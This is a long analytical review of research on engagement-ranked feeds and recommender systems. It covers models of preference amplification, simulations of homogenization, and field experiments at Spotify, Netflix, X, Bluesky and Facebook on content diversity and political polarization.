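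Now that X publishes its weights, creators can tailor posts to them. Hutchinson presents the August figures as guidance on what to post. In those figures, copying a post's link is worth about 20 points, 40 times as much as a like. Asking readers to copy the link raises a post's score only if the network predicts that such posts will get their links copied, because the weight multiplies that prediction.

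X has tried to stop people from exploiting the formula in this way. It labels posts written to get replies, shares or clicks, and says that a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this penalty was in force, because one switch was missing from the public code.

Creators have a strong incentive to copy what succeeds, but they can't easily tell why it succeeded. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which a TikTok account's most viewed video was, on average, 64 times as popular as its median video. He also describes research on Twitter in which knowing a tweet's content barely improved predictions of how widely it would spread. A politician whose one viral post happened to be an insult may therefore overestimate how much insults help posts spread.

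This route back from engagement to content does not need retraining, because creators could learn which posts did well and write more like them even if the ranker never changed. That complicates the test of maintenance proposed earlier, in which the platform stops crediting the ranker for reactions that division produces. Hostile posts could still attract audiences, giving creators a reason to keep writing them. And because creators post to both groups of users at once, their behaviour would make the groups harder to compare.

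### Users drift towards what they see

A user's tastes may also shift while a ranker is learning them. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of what happens if they do.

Each item in the model has a fixed list of features, x, such as a film's genre and length. The ranker keeps a matching list, u, of estimates of how much the user values each feature. It multiplies the matching entries and adds the results to get the item's score, s. It then predicts the probability that the user will like the item as σ(s), an S-shaped function that equals 50% at a score of 0 and approaches 100% at high scores and 0% at low ones. The ranker shows higher-scoring items more often, and after each reaction it adjusts u to reduce its prediction error.

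The drift assumption concerns the user's real probability of liking the item:

real probability = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) ≈ 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

The drift function, r, has the same sign as the score. Its magnitude is largest at scores of about ±0.7 and shrinks at extreme scores because people with firm opinions are unlikely to change them much. The sensitivity, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how easily the user is influenced. The factor α only keeps the result between 0 and 1.

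For an item with a score of 0.7 and a user with a sensitivity of 0.5, the ranker predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the real chance is about 83%. The user likes such items more often than predicted, so the ranker raises the score. At the new score, the real chance is still above the prediction, so the score rises further. For an item with a score of −0.7, the ranker predicts a 33% chance and the real chance is about 17%, so the score keeps falling.

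This process could settle down only at a fixed point, a value of u at which the ranker's average correction is zero. One exists at u = 0, where every item scores 0, the ranker predicts 50% for everything and there is no drift. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this is the only fixed point if the items have "full rank", which means roughly that every direction a user's taste could take shows up in at least some items. If a direction were missing from all of them, the ranker would get no feedback about it, and there could be other fixed points along that direction.

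They also prove that, with full-rank items and any starting point other than zero, u gets longer at every step. The case of one item with one feature shows why:

new u = (1 + c · x²) · old u

Here c is a positive number that depends on how fast the ranker learns, how sensitive the user is and how likely the ranker is to show the item. The multiplier is always greater than 1, so slight likes and dislikes both grow, which makes zero an unstable equilibrium. If the features are also uncorrelated across items, every non-zero score moves away from zero without changing sign.

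These conditions are mild, so the result depends mostly on the drift assumption, which is that users always move further in the direction they already lean. Nobody in the model gets bored or has a stable taste to return to. The theorem shows what would happen if people were like this, but it isn't evidence that they are. The steps shrink as scores become extreme, and the paper leaves open how fast the amplification happens.

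Kalimeris and colleagues ran simulations using 100,000 artificial items and real ratings of films and songs, and u grew in every case. Recommendations concentrated on items similar to those the user seemed to like at the start. This happened faster when the ranker more strongly favoured its top-scoring items, and the effects were larger for more sensitive users. When a user leaned towards one type of item, that type's share of recommendations kept growing even if it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Making the ranker's updates smaller over time kept the recommendations more varied.

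The model describes a single user, so the pattern across a platform depends on users' initial leanings as well as on amplification. Users who start with opposite leanings would move apart, while users who all lean slightly the same way could end up with similar strong preferences.

The paper also describes an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. The researchers selected users for whom a classifier had labeled more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week as borderline nudity. For the treatment group, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The experiment ran for three weeks with about 37,000 users in each group. Treated users saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and their overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

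That result counts against the idea that an engagement-based ranker already maximizes engagement. For these users, the ordinary ranker showed more borderline videos than was good for engagement. The experiment is weaker evidence for drift in users' tastes, because it measured what people saw and how much they interacted, not what they had come to want. Their tastes may have shifted, or the ranker may have overestimated a taste that never changed.

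## Does the loop make people's choices alike?

If a ranker shifts people's tastes, it might push them together or apart, depending on where they start. But people's choices can also converge while their tastes stay the same, because the ranker keeps showing them the same things. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) used a simulation to argue that engagement loops cause this kind of convergence, and other researchers have been rerunning and disputing it since.

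### The simulation behind the claim

The simulation has 100 users whose tastes never change. At each step ten new items appear, and every user picks one item they haven't had before. The choice depends on how much they expect to like the item and how high the ranker has placed it. Chaney and colleagues tried four ordinary rankers. Three ranked items by popularity, by descriptive tags (content filtering) and by what a user's friends had chosen. The fourth used matrix factorization, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and item from past choices and multiplies them to predict what the user will like.

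People with similar tastes would choose some of the same things even with perfect recommendations. The simulation therefore includes an "ideal" ranker with access to everyone's true tastes. Only similarity beyond what this ranker produces counts as homogenization.

The measure of similarity is again the Jaccard index, the fraction of two users' combined items that they share. Suppose Ana likes drama and horror, and Ben likes drama and science fiction. With ideal recommendations, both watch the same two dramas, Ana adds two horror films, and Ben adds two science fiction films. They share 2 films out of 6, so their index is about 0.33. With an ordinary ranker, they might watch the same three dramas and one other film each. They would then share 3 films out of 5, so their index would be 0.6. The excess similarity is the difference between the two indexes, about 0.27.

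*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses a similar example to explain how a loop could cause this. By chance, the ranker first recommends dramas to both users, and both rate them highly. It retrains on those ratings and recommends more dramas. Because it never recommends science fiction to Ben, it gets no data that would distinguish him from Ana.

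Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person most similar to them by the ranker's estimates. When they trained each ranker only once, the pairs became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it at every step, the excess similarity kept growing, without a matching increase in how much users liked what they chose. Users who benefited less from their recommendations also tended to have more excess similarity.

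### A difference of one line

The result depends heavily on which users are compared. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months reproducing it. They first paired each user with the person whose true tastes were closest, so every ranker had the same pairs throughout. Matrix factorization and content filtering then made users *less* alike than the ideal ranker did. Basing the pairs on the ranker's estimates, which change each time it retrains, differed by one line of code out of hundreds, but every ranker then made users more alike.

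Winecoff and colleagues consider both methods reasonable, but the methods measure different things. A ranker shows similar items to people it estimates to be similar, so comparing those people picks up overlap that the estimates create. Comparing people who really have similar tastes tests whether they end up with as much in common as they would under perfect recommendations. They will have less in common if the ranker doesn't detect that their tastes are similar.

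Neither method directly tests whether a whole population is converging. That requires comparing users paired at random, which Chaney and colleagues also did. With repeated retraining, all four ordinary rankers made users more alike than the ideal ranker did. Ranking by popularity had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The dispute over how to pair users doesn't affect this result.

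It still doesn't show that feedback was responsible, because a ranker might make people's choices alike even if it learned from unbiased data. Krauth and colleagues separated the two possibilities by comparing two versions of a matrix-factorization ranker. One learned from ratings of its own recommendations, as in an engagement loop, and the other from ratings of randomly chosen items, so its recommendations didn't affect its training data.

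Krauth and colleagues found that feedback made different users' recommendations more alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but less alike in a rebuilt version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. A correction that Krauth and colleagues designed, which reweights the training data to undo feedback, reduced similarity in the film simulation and increased it in the other. They conclude that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than feedback. So a platform could have an engagement loop and increasingly similar users without the loop being the cause.

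### Broader baskets, fewer bestsellers

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started from the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. It used six months of data to set up the rankers and the simulated customers, then simulated two years of choices, retraining the rankers every month. It varied the adoption rate, the probability that a customer picks from a list of 20 recommendations instead of choosing independently.

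As adoption rose from zero to one, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly. The average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the ranker. But across the store, most rankers concentrated demand on fewer products, and collective diversity fell by as much as 28%.

Each person's consumption can become more varied even as the total range of items consumed narrows. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which four users each consume a different item. If a ranker then leads all four to consume the same two items, each person goes from one item to two, while the number of different items consumed across the group falls from four to two.

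Whether the simulated Amazon customers became more alike depended on which ranking algorithm was used. At full adoption, LightGCN, which learns from the network of who bought what, recommended only the 20 most popular products, and the average similarity between customers rose by 110%. Under NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate ranker tested, similarity fell by up to 33%.

Evidence from real shoppers gives some support for the contrast between individual and collective diversity. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which two collaborative filtering algorithms, which recommend items by comparing customers' behaviour, made individuals' purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse.

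In their 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues revised the more optimistic half of their result. Customers who follow more recommendations end the simulation with more evenly spread purchases than those who follow fewer, but at any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity falls from month to month. The adoption rate mostly affects the level from which diversity declines.

The paper attributes this decline to the feedback loop. But it reports a decline at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows recommendations, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. The rule for independent choices may contribute, because it draws 40% of each customer's options from the things that customer has bought most often.

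Similarity between users also rose markedly over time in the simulation based on Amazon data, then began to level off. It fell very slightly in the simulation based on the music service Last.fm, where users could choose from 9,254 artists rather than 1,448 products.

### The opposite result at Spotify

Holtz and colleagues analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify showed each of them a shelf of ten podcasts. In the control group, the podcasts were the most popular ones among people of the same gender, age group and country. In the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographics.

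They measured the diversity of each person's listening with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all the listening is in one podcast category and rises as it spreads over more categories. They measured diversity between listeners by how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix.

| Measure | Popular podcasts | Personalized podcasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who streamed any podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36% |
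| Podcast streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +29% |
| Diversity within a listener's streams | 0.620 | 0.549 | −12% |
| Diversity between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6% |
| Concentration of streams on top podcasts (Gini) | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7% |

Personalization narrowed each person's listening, which strengthened the filter bubble, and made listeners less alike, which weakened homogenization. This is the reverse of the retail pattern.

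Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results could conflict with earlier retail research because of differences in the algorithm, the setting or the measure. They measured categories of content, while the retail studies measured sales of individual products. The difference in measure can't explain all of the conflict, because the last row of the table also shows less concentration for individual podcasts.

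The comparison group probably matters too. Spotify compared personalized recommendations with lists of popular podcasts, which steer everyone in a demographic group towards the same ten shows. In the Amazon simulation, the baseline was customers choosing for themselves. The same ranker could make people's choices more alike than they would be without recommendations, but less alike than a bestseller list would make them.

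### When the recommendations stopped

Holtz and colleagues followed the same users for about eleven weeks after the experiment. The differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. During the experiment, treatment-group users who found podcasts outside the home screen, for instance by searching, had also listened a little more narrowly than control-group users who did the same. That difference faded too.

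The pattern faded quickly once the recommendations stopped, which suggests that they were sustaining it and that listeners' habits alone could not. If two weeks of narrower listening had changed what people wanted, the pattern should have lasted longer. This counts against one form of the maintenance claim, in which a ranker changes people's tastes and the new tastes then preserve the pattern. But two weeks is short, and years of personalized recommendations might leave more lasting habits.

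The experiment could not test whether narrower listening helps to sustain the recommendations that produce it. Spotify chose the recommendations using data from before the experiment and never updated them, so narrower listening could not cause narrower recommendations. In a complete engagement loop, it might cause them and could then help to sustain them. To test this, a platform would have to keep recommending podcasts to everyone, but let the ranker learn from listeners' reactions in only one group.

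The later weeks are also harder to interpret. In late May, Spotify relaunched the personalized shelf for all users, including the former control group. From then on, the groups could have become similar because both were getting personalized recommendations, so only the first few weeks show what happened when the shelf went away.

### Does similarity raise engagement?

Homogenization would have to raise engagement to sustain itself in the way the popular claim suggests. It might do so by making clicks easier to predict. If people choose alike, one person's clicks are good evidence of what another will click on, so the ranker needs less data about each person. Better predictions could then bring more clicks.

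The simulations can't show whether this happens, because they fix the amount of engagement in advance, no matter how alike the simulated people become. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users always choose one item per step. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, customers buy as many items each day as the real customers did.

An experiment at Netflix provides better evidence. It ran for 60 days in 2025 on more than 8.5 million subscribers and is reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). Netflix froze the ranker for one group and kept improving it for the other. The improvements increased both viewing and the share of viewing that came from recommendations. They also shifted viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little change for the most obscure.

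Aridor and colleagues explain this with a simple model. When a ranker has too little data to predict which title a person would like best, it recommends a hit. Someone who would have loved a less famous crime series sees the hit instead, and may watch nothing. A better ranker recommends the series, so the person watches more and the hit loses some of its share. Obscure titles gain little, because they generate too little data and few people would like them best.

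If this is right, poor prediction is part of the reason viewing concentrates on hits, and a company that improves its predictions to raise engagement will reduce that concentration. This weakens the argument from predictability. People who all watch the hits are easy to predict, but that doesn't benefit a platform if they would rather watch something it fails to offer them.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, reach a compatible result with a statistical model of two million American Netflix users. They estimate that replacing the current ranker with one based on popularity would reduce engagement by 12% and make consumption less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and add very little diversity. So variety by itself doesn't seem to raise engagement either, whereas matching titles to people does.

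The Netflix experiment measured how viewing was distributed over titles, not how much any two subscribers' viewing overlapped. Because the improvements changed both the accuracy of the recommendations and the concentration of viewing, we can't tell whether lower concentration contributed to the extra viewing. But engagement clearly can rise while concentration falls, and at Spotify it rose while listeners became less alike.

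The narrowing of each person's own consumption at Spotify came with 29% more streaming, but it may not have caused the increase. Holtz and colleagues estimate that all the extra streams came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts, and their listening became about 11% less diverse. These estimates assume that age, gender and the age of the account are enough to tell the two kinds of listener apart. If they are roughly right, narrowing existing listeners' choices did not increase their streaming during the experiment.

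Less diverse listening might hurt the company later. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study of Spotify in which users with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. This is only a correlation, and enthusiastic listeners may both explore more and stay longer.

Even if homogenization doesn't raise engagement, the way engineers evaluate rankers could sustain it. Chaney and colleagues warn that when engineers test a new ranker on records of past choices, rankers similar to the one that influenced those choices score better. If the old ranker led everyone to the hits, a new one that recommends hits will appear accurate, while one that would suit people better may appear to fail. Engineers who relied on such tests could keep choosing rankers that make people's choices alike. A live A/B test would make this mistake less likely, because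 users can respond to what the new ranker recommends.

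## Does engagement ranking polarize?

To polarize people in the way critics describe, an engagement ranker would have to show them more divisive posts than they would otherwise see, and those posts would have to push them further apart. A ranker can change what people see without changing how they feel about one another. There is good evidence that engagement rankers make feeds more divisive, but the evidence on attitudes is harder to interpret, partly because turning a ranker off doesn't simply reverse the effect of turning it on.

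### What appears in feeds

In the February 2023 Twitter experiment, participants rated tweets from the engagement-based and chronological feeds, mixed in random order. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political out-groups than the chronological ones. Both differences were 0.24 standard deviations, based on the spread among tweets in the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones.

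Since the chronological feed came only from accounts that people followed, the algorithm had an effect beyond their choice of accounts. To check whether people preferred the angrier posts, the researchers asked them, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, people rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological one.

The researchers then simulated a feed of the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less hostile, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it less one-sided.

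Auditing a feed with real users is difficult because the users and the ranker keep influencing each other. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) instead used 1,120 X accounts controlled by the language model GPT-4o. Each account had one of 14 personas based on census data and a survey of American political types. From 5 to 28 November 2024, the accounts browsed X eight times a day, splitting their sessions equally between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

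Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, making up about 5.4% of posts compared with 3.9%. Posts that set social groups against each other in moral terms, which Morosini and colleagues call polarizing, were 32.3% more common, making up about 18.5% of the algorithmic feed compared with 14% of the chronological one.

The effects differed greatly between personas, which the averages don't show. Left-leaning accounts saw 80% more toxic posts in the algorithmic feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant increase. Right-leaning posts became more common for both groups. Left-leaning posts became 17% less common for right-leaning accounts and did not change significantly for left-leaning ones. If the algorithm were only giving people more of what they agreed with, left-leaning accounts should have seen more left-leaning posts.

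Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes another study in which X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with users' stated values. X's algorithm gives heavy weight to replies, including angry ones, which could produce this result without anyone at X intending it, even though replies made up less than 7% of interactions.

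An audit with software accounts measures only what the platform shows them. The personas are fixed, so nothing they read can change their politics. GPT-4o may also like different posts and follow different accounts than a person would, and its instructions nudged it to react at least once every five posts. The accounts were new, so X had little history to use in choosing what to show them.

Results from X can't show whether engagement ranking in general has these effects, because X's algorithm may also reflect other aims of the company or its owner. Researchers could build the rankers themselves on Bluesky, a social network with a more open design. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an eight-week experiment there around the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans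 to one of three feeds: one that ranked posts by predicted engagement, one that showed the newest posts first, and a "diversified" one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed consistently showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the direction matches the results from X, and here the researchers knew what the ranker was optimizing for.

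All these comparisons may understate the loop's total effect on content, because posts that people write to rank well also appear in chronological feeds.

### Why extreme posts rise

One explanation for these results is that hostility itself attracts reactions. Another is that people with extreme views like and share more. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, shows that this alone can lead a ranker to promote extreme content.

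In their model, people look for news about an uncertain matter, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Every person and news item has a position on a line, and most positions are near the truth. People click on an item from a ranked list. They are more likely to choose items near the top, and most prefer items from their own side. After reading, they may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if its position is close to their own.

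People far from the middle are more likely to highlight. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that someone is willing to highlight at all is

p(z) = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the person's distance from the middle in standard deviations. This is 0 for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at a distance of one standard deviation and 86% at two.

The ranker sorts items by popularity, which it calculates as

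popularity = clicks + η · highlights

where η is the extra weight of a highlight. Suppose a moderate article has 100 clicks and 10 highlights, and an extreme one has 80 clicks and 40 highlights. If η is 0, the moderate article leads by 100 to 80. If η is 1, the extreme article leads by 120 to 110. Its higher position then brings it more clicks, including some from moderates who would never have shared it.

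Clicks cluster around the truth when highlights have no weight, but form two clusters, one on each side, when the weight is large. Germano and colleagues measure polarization as the distance between the average item clicked by people on the left and the average item clicked by people on the right. In a simulation, this distance rose from 1.8 to 2.8 when they increased η, the weight on highlights, from 0 to 100. The average distance between what people read and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Total engagement also rises with η, so a company that cares only about engagement has a reason to choose a high weight.

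Personalizing the ranking in the model increases polarization further. The personalized ranker keeps separate popularity counts for people on the left and right, and gives less weight to reactions from the other side. Personalization also raises engagement, but it doesn't move what people read further from the truth on average.

The model depends on the assumption that people with extreme views react more. Germano and colleagues support it with research on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which sharing of political news was concentrated at the two ideological extremes. Sharing of sport and entertainment showed no such pattern, so the likely reason is that people with strong views are keener to share political news, not that Facebook has few moderates.

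However, nobody in the model changes their mind. The polarization is in what people read, and their beliefs would move apart only if they shifted towards what they read.

Two experiments tested the mechanism on people. In the first, described in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, 432 Americans saw lists of ten articles in random order. Each list covered a single event, with articles from outlets across the political spectrum. Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to click on it, so the top article was roughly 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one, other things being equal. People also preferred articles from their own side. After reading, about half of those with strong left or right views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

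In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists of articles that changed with earlier participants' choices. Some saw a shared list ranked only by clicks. Others saw separate lists for the left, centre and right, in which a click earned an article 1 point and a like or share added another 100. With the separate lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and these clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. People in the centre did not change their choices significantly.

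So the loop can shift what real people read, at least under these conditions. The experiment changed personalization and the weight of likes and shares together, so it can't show how much each contributed, though the simulations suggest that personalization matters more for polarization. Each combination of topic and ranking method also had only three lists, too few to establish statistical significance by comparing whole lists. The significant results come from comparing individual clicks or small groups of them, and clicks on the same list influence one another.

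### Do divisive feeds change readers?

Early evidence on attitudes came mainly from Facebook and Instagram, where Meta let academics change people's feeds before the 2020 American election. In one experiment, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. According to Germano and colleagues, Facebook's algorithmic feed had kept people on the platform longer and shown them more like-minded sources and fewer moderate ones. In another, removing reshared posts reduced both time on Facebook and clicks on partisan news. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarization over about three months.

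These experiments showed that a feed can change a lot without measurably changing how people feel about the other party. But the experiments tested removing a ranker or feature that people had already been using, which affects how to interpret the null results.

In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment that did change affective polarization. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, then moved them up or down the feed without deleting any or otherwise changing X's ranking. Moving them up increased affective polarization, and moving them down reduced it.

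In a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Beckwith writes that even small changes in exposure altered people's feelings within days. The tool works only in web browsers, as the science journalist Makin reports in *Scientific American*, so it could not have changed what participants saw in the X app on their phones. The effect may therefore be larger with fuller exposure.

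This is strong evidence that hostile posts can make people dislike the other party more. In the 2023 Twitter experiment, people also reported feeling worse about their political out-group, by 0.17 standard deviations, after reading tweets chosen by the algorithm. But the experiment recorded only their immediate reactions.

Feeds can also change what people believe about others. In the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. These effects are closer to perceived polarization than to affective polarization.

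Such beliefs could still affect behaviour. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Engagement ranking filled their feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured their own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, which influenced how many they intended to post themselves. On Bluesky, however, the engagement feed did not significantly change how people posted, liked or shared over eight weeks. Stated intentions in a simulation are weaker evidence than behaviour on a real network, although eight weeks may be too short for habits to change.

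### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose either feed. About 76% of the American participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some people had to switch while others kept the feed they already had. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

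This amounts to two experiments, one for each starting feed. Comparing people who switched feeds with people who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 who started with the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed. The table shows both effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
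|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

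Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. This is probably not because there were too few participants, since the switch-off comparison had about three times as many people as the switch-on one.

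The change in opinions fits what the algorithmic feed showed people. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

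Affective polarization did not change in either direction. A shift to the right also does not necessarily widen the gap between the two parties. Suppose Democrats average 3 and Republicans average 7 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). If everyone moves half a point to the right, the gap is still 4, but if only Republicans move, it grows to 4.5.

The results look more like the second case. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change in opinions, while Democrats' views barely moved. This would widen the gap between the parties on those issues, which is a form of ideological polarization. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test differences between groups reliably, so this pattern is tentative.

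### What followed accounts preserve

To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues examined which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed. Those who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative political activists, than those who had left it off. Those who had switched it off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who had left it on.

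Suppose the algorithm shows Maria posts by ten activists she has never heard of, and she follows them. She then returns to the chronological feed, which shows posts by the accounts she follows, including the ten activists. The algorithm no longer chooses her posts, but its earlier choices still influence what she reads.

The researchers checked part of this directly by comparing the chronological feeds of both groups. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed with the chronological setting. There was no such difference before the experiment.

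Suppose a researcher tests the algorithm's influence by comparing Maria with Tom, who also found the ten activists through the algorithm but never switched it off. Both still read the activists' posts, so their opinions may be equally conservative, and the researcher might conclude that the algorithm has no effect. To detect its influence, the researcher would need to compare Maria with someone similar who had never used the algorithm.

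A null result from switching off algorithmic ranking therefore suggests only that a few more weeks of it make little difference to people who have already used it for a long time. It doesn't show what their opinions would be if they had never used it. The Meta experiments have the same problem, because the researchers took algorithmic feeds away from people who had already been using them.

Experiments in which people leave a platform give this explanation some support, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. But people who deactivate Facebook also lose their friends' posts, their groups and some of their news, so many things other than followed accounts could explain the result.

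The main weakness of the explanation is that nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The experiment measured the effect of switching it on in people who had chosen the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off in people who mostly had the default. These two groups could respond differently. Chronological users were slightly older and better educated, and may have cared more about controlling what they saw. Adjusting for the measured differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers couldn't rule out unmeasured ones. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users, then switch it off for half of them and see whether their opinions moved back.

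If followed accounts do preserve the effect, it persists without the feedback that the maintenance claim requires. The accounts remain in Maria's feed because she hasn't unfollowed them, and they would remain even if X stopped recording her clicks. The podcast listening on Spotify had no similar mechanism to sustain it and reverted quickly when the recommendations stopped. So the engagement loop does not necessarily sustain a ranker's lasting effects.

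### The missing effect on affective polarization

Affective polarization stayed the same when people on X switched the algorithm on, even though the audits found that X's algorithm promotes hostile posts and Piccardi and colleagues found that such posts increase affective polarization. Followed accounts can't explain this result, because those people had been using the chronological feed and a new effect could have appeared.

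The results may differ because switching feeds changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts. On X in 2023, posts by entertainment accounts were about 21% more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by news organizations were much rarer. If jokes and celebrity gossip make people less hostile, or less news gives them fewer reasons for anger, these changes could offset the effect of the hostile posts. This explanation is more plausible than the amount of hostile content, since Piccardi and colleagues found that even small changes in exposure mattered. X's algorithm may also have changed between the summer of 2023 and the 2024 campaign.

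Piccardi and colleagues provide the better evidence on whether hostile posts polarize readers, but Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm as X ran it, so their study is better evidence on whether the algorithm polarized X's users. On the present evidence, that algorithm made feeds more divisive and influenced political opinions, but seven weeks of using it did not make people like the other party any less.

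Experiments on individual users could still miss an effect on the whole population. A participant who switches feeds still reads posts written to do well under the ranker most people use, and still has friends who talk about what it shows them. If these posts and conversations made users of both feeds angrier, comparing the feeds would miss much of the effect.

Germano and colleagues looked for a population-wide effect of Facebook's 2018 decision to give more weight to shares and reactions. They used surveys from Italy and the United States, taken before and after the change, to compare people who relied on the internet, and especially Facebook, for political information with people who did not. The first group became more likely to report extreme political positions, and its affective polarization grew relative to the other group's. The increase in extreme positions may have taken time to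 appear, which would help explain why experiments lasting a few weeks or months find little effect.

These surveys captured a change that reached everyone on Facebook, including the people who wrote the posts. But people chose whether to get political information from Facebook, and those who did may have responded differently to other events of the period. Slower effects are harder to separate from the effects of those events.

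## Does polarization raise engagement and so sustain itself?

For polarization to sustain itself through the engagement loop, more divided people must engage more, and their extra engagement must help keep them divided (Elster's fifth condition). Most of the evidence people cite for this compares posts, and shows that hostile ones get more clicks and shares than friendly ones. That could be true even if a more polarized population engaged no more than a less polarized one.

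Suppose each user spends 30 minutes a day on a platform, ten of them on political insults. If these users came to like the other party more, they might lose interest in the insults and either leave after 20 minutes or spend the other ten on football. The insults drew attention in both cases, but polarization added to total engagement only if the users would otherwise have left. Polarization could also raise engagement even if insults were no more popular than policy news, because strong partisans may read more politics of every kind.

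### Hostile posts and reactions

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the other side, such as "leftist" or the name of an opposing politician. On average, each additional such word was associated with 67% higher odds that a post was shared. Words about the poster's own side had no significant association with sharing, so a general interest in politics doesn't explain the result.

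Counting words is a rough way to find hostility, though. One of the most shared posts announced Donald Trump's impeachment, which was major news as well as a mention of an opponent. The study is also correlational, and the platforms' rankers may already have been promoting such posts. The pattern also depends on events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* reports that hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement in 2024, but solidarity with one's own side became a stronger predictor right after the assassination attempt on Trump and right after Joe Biden withdrew from the election.

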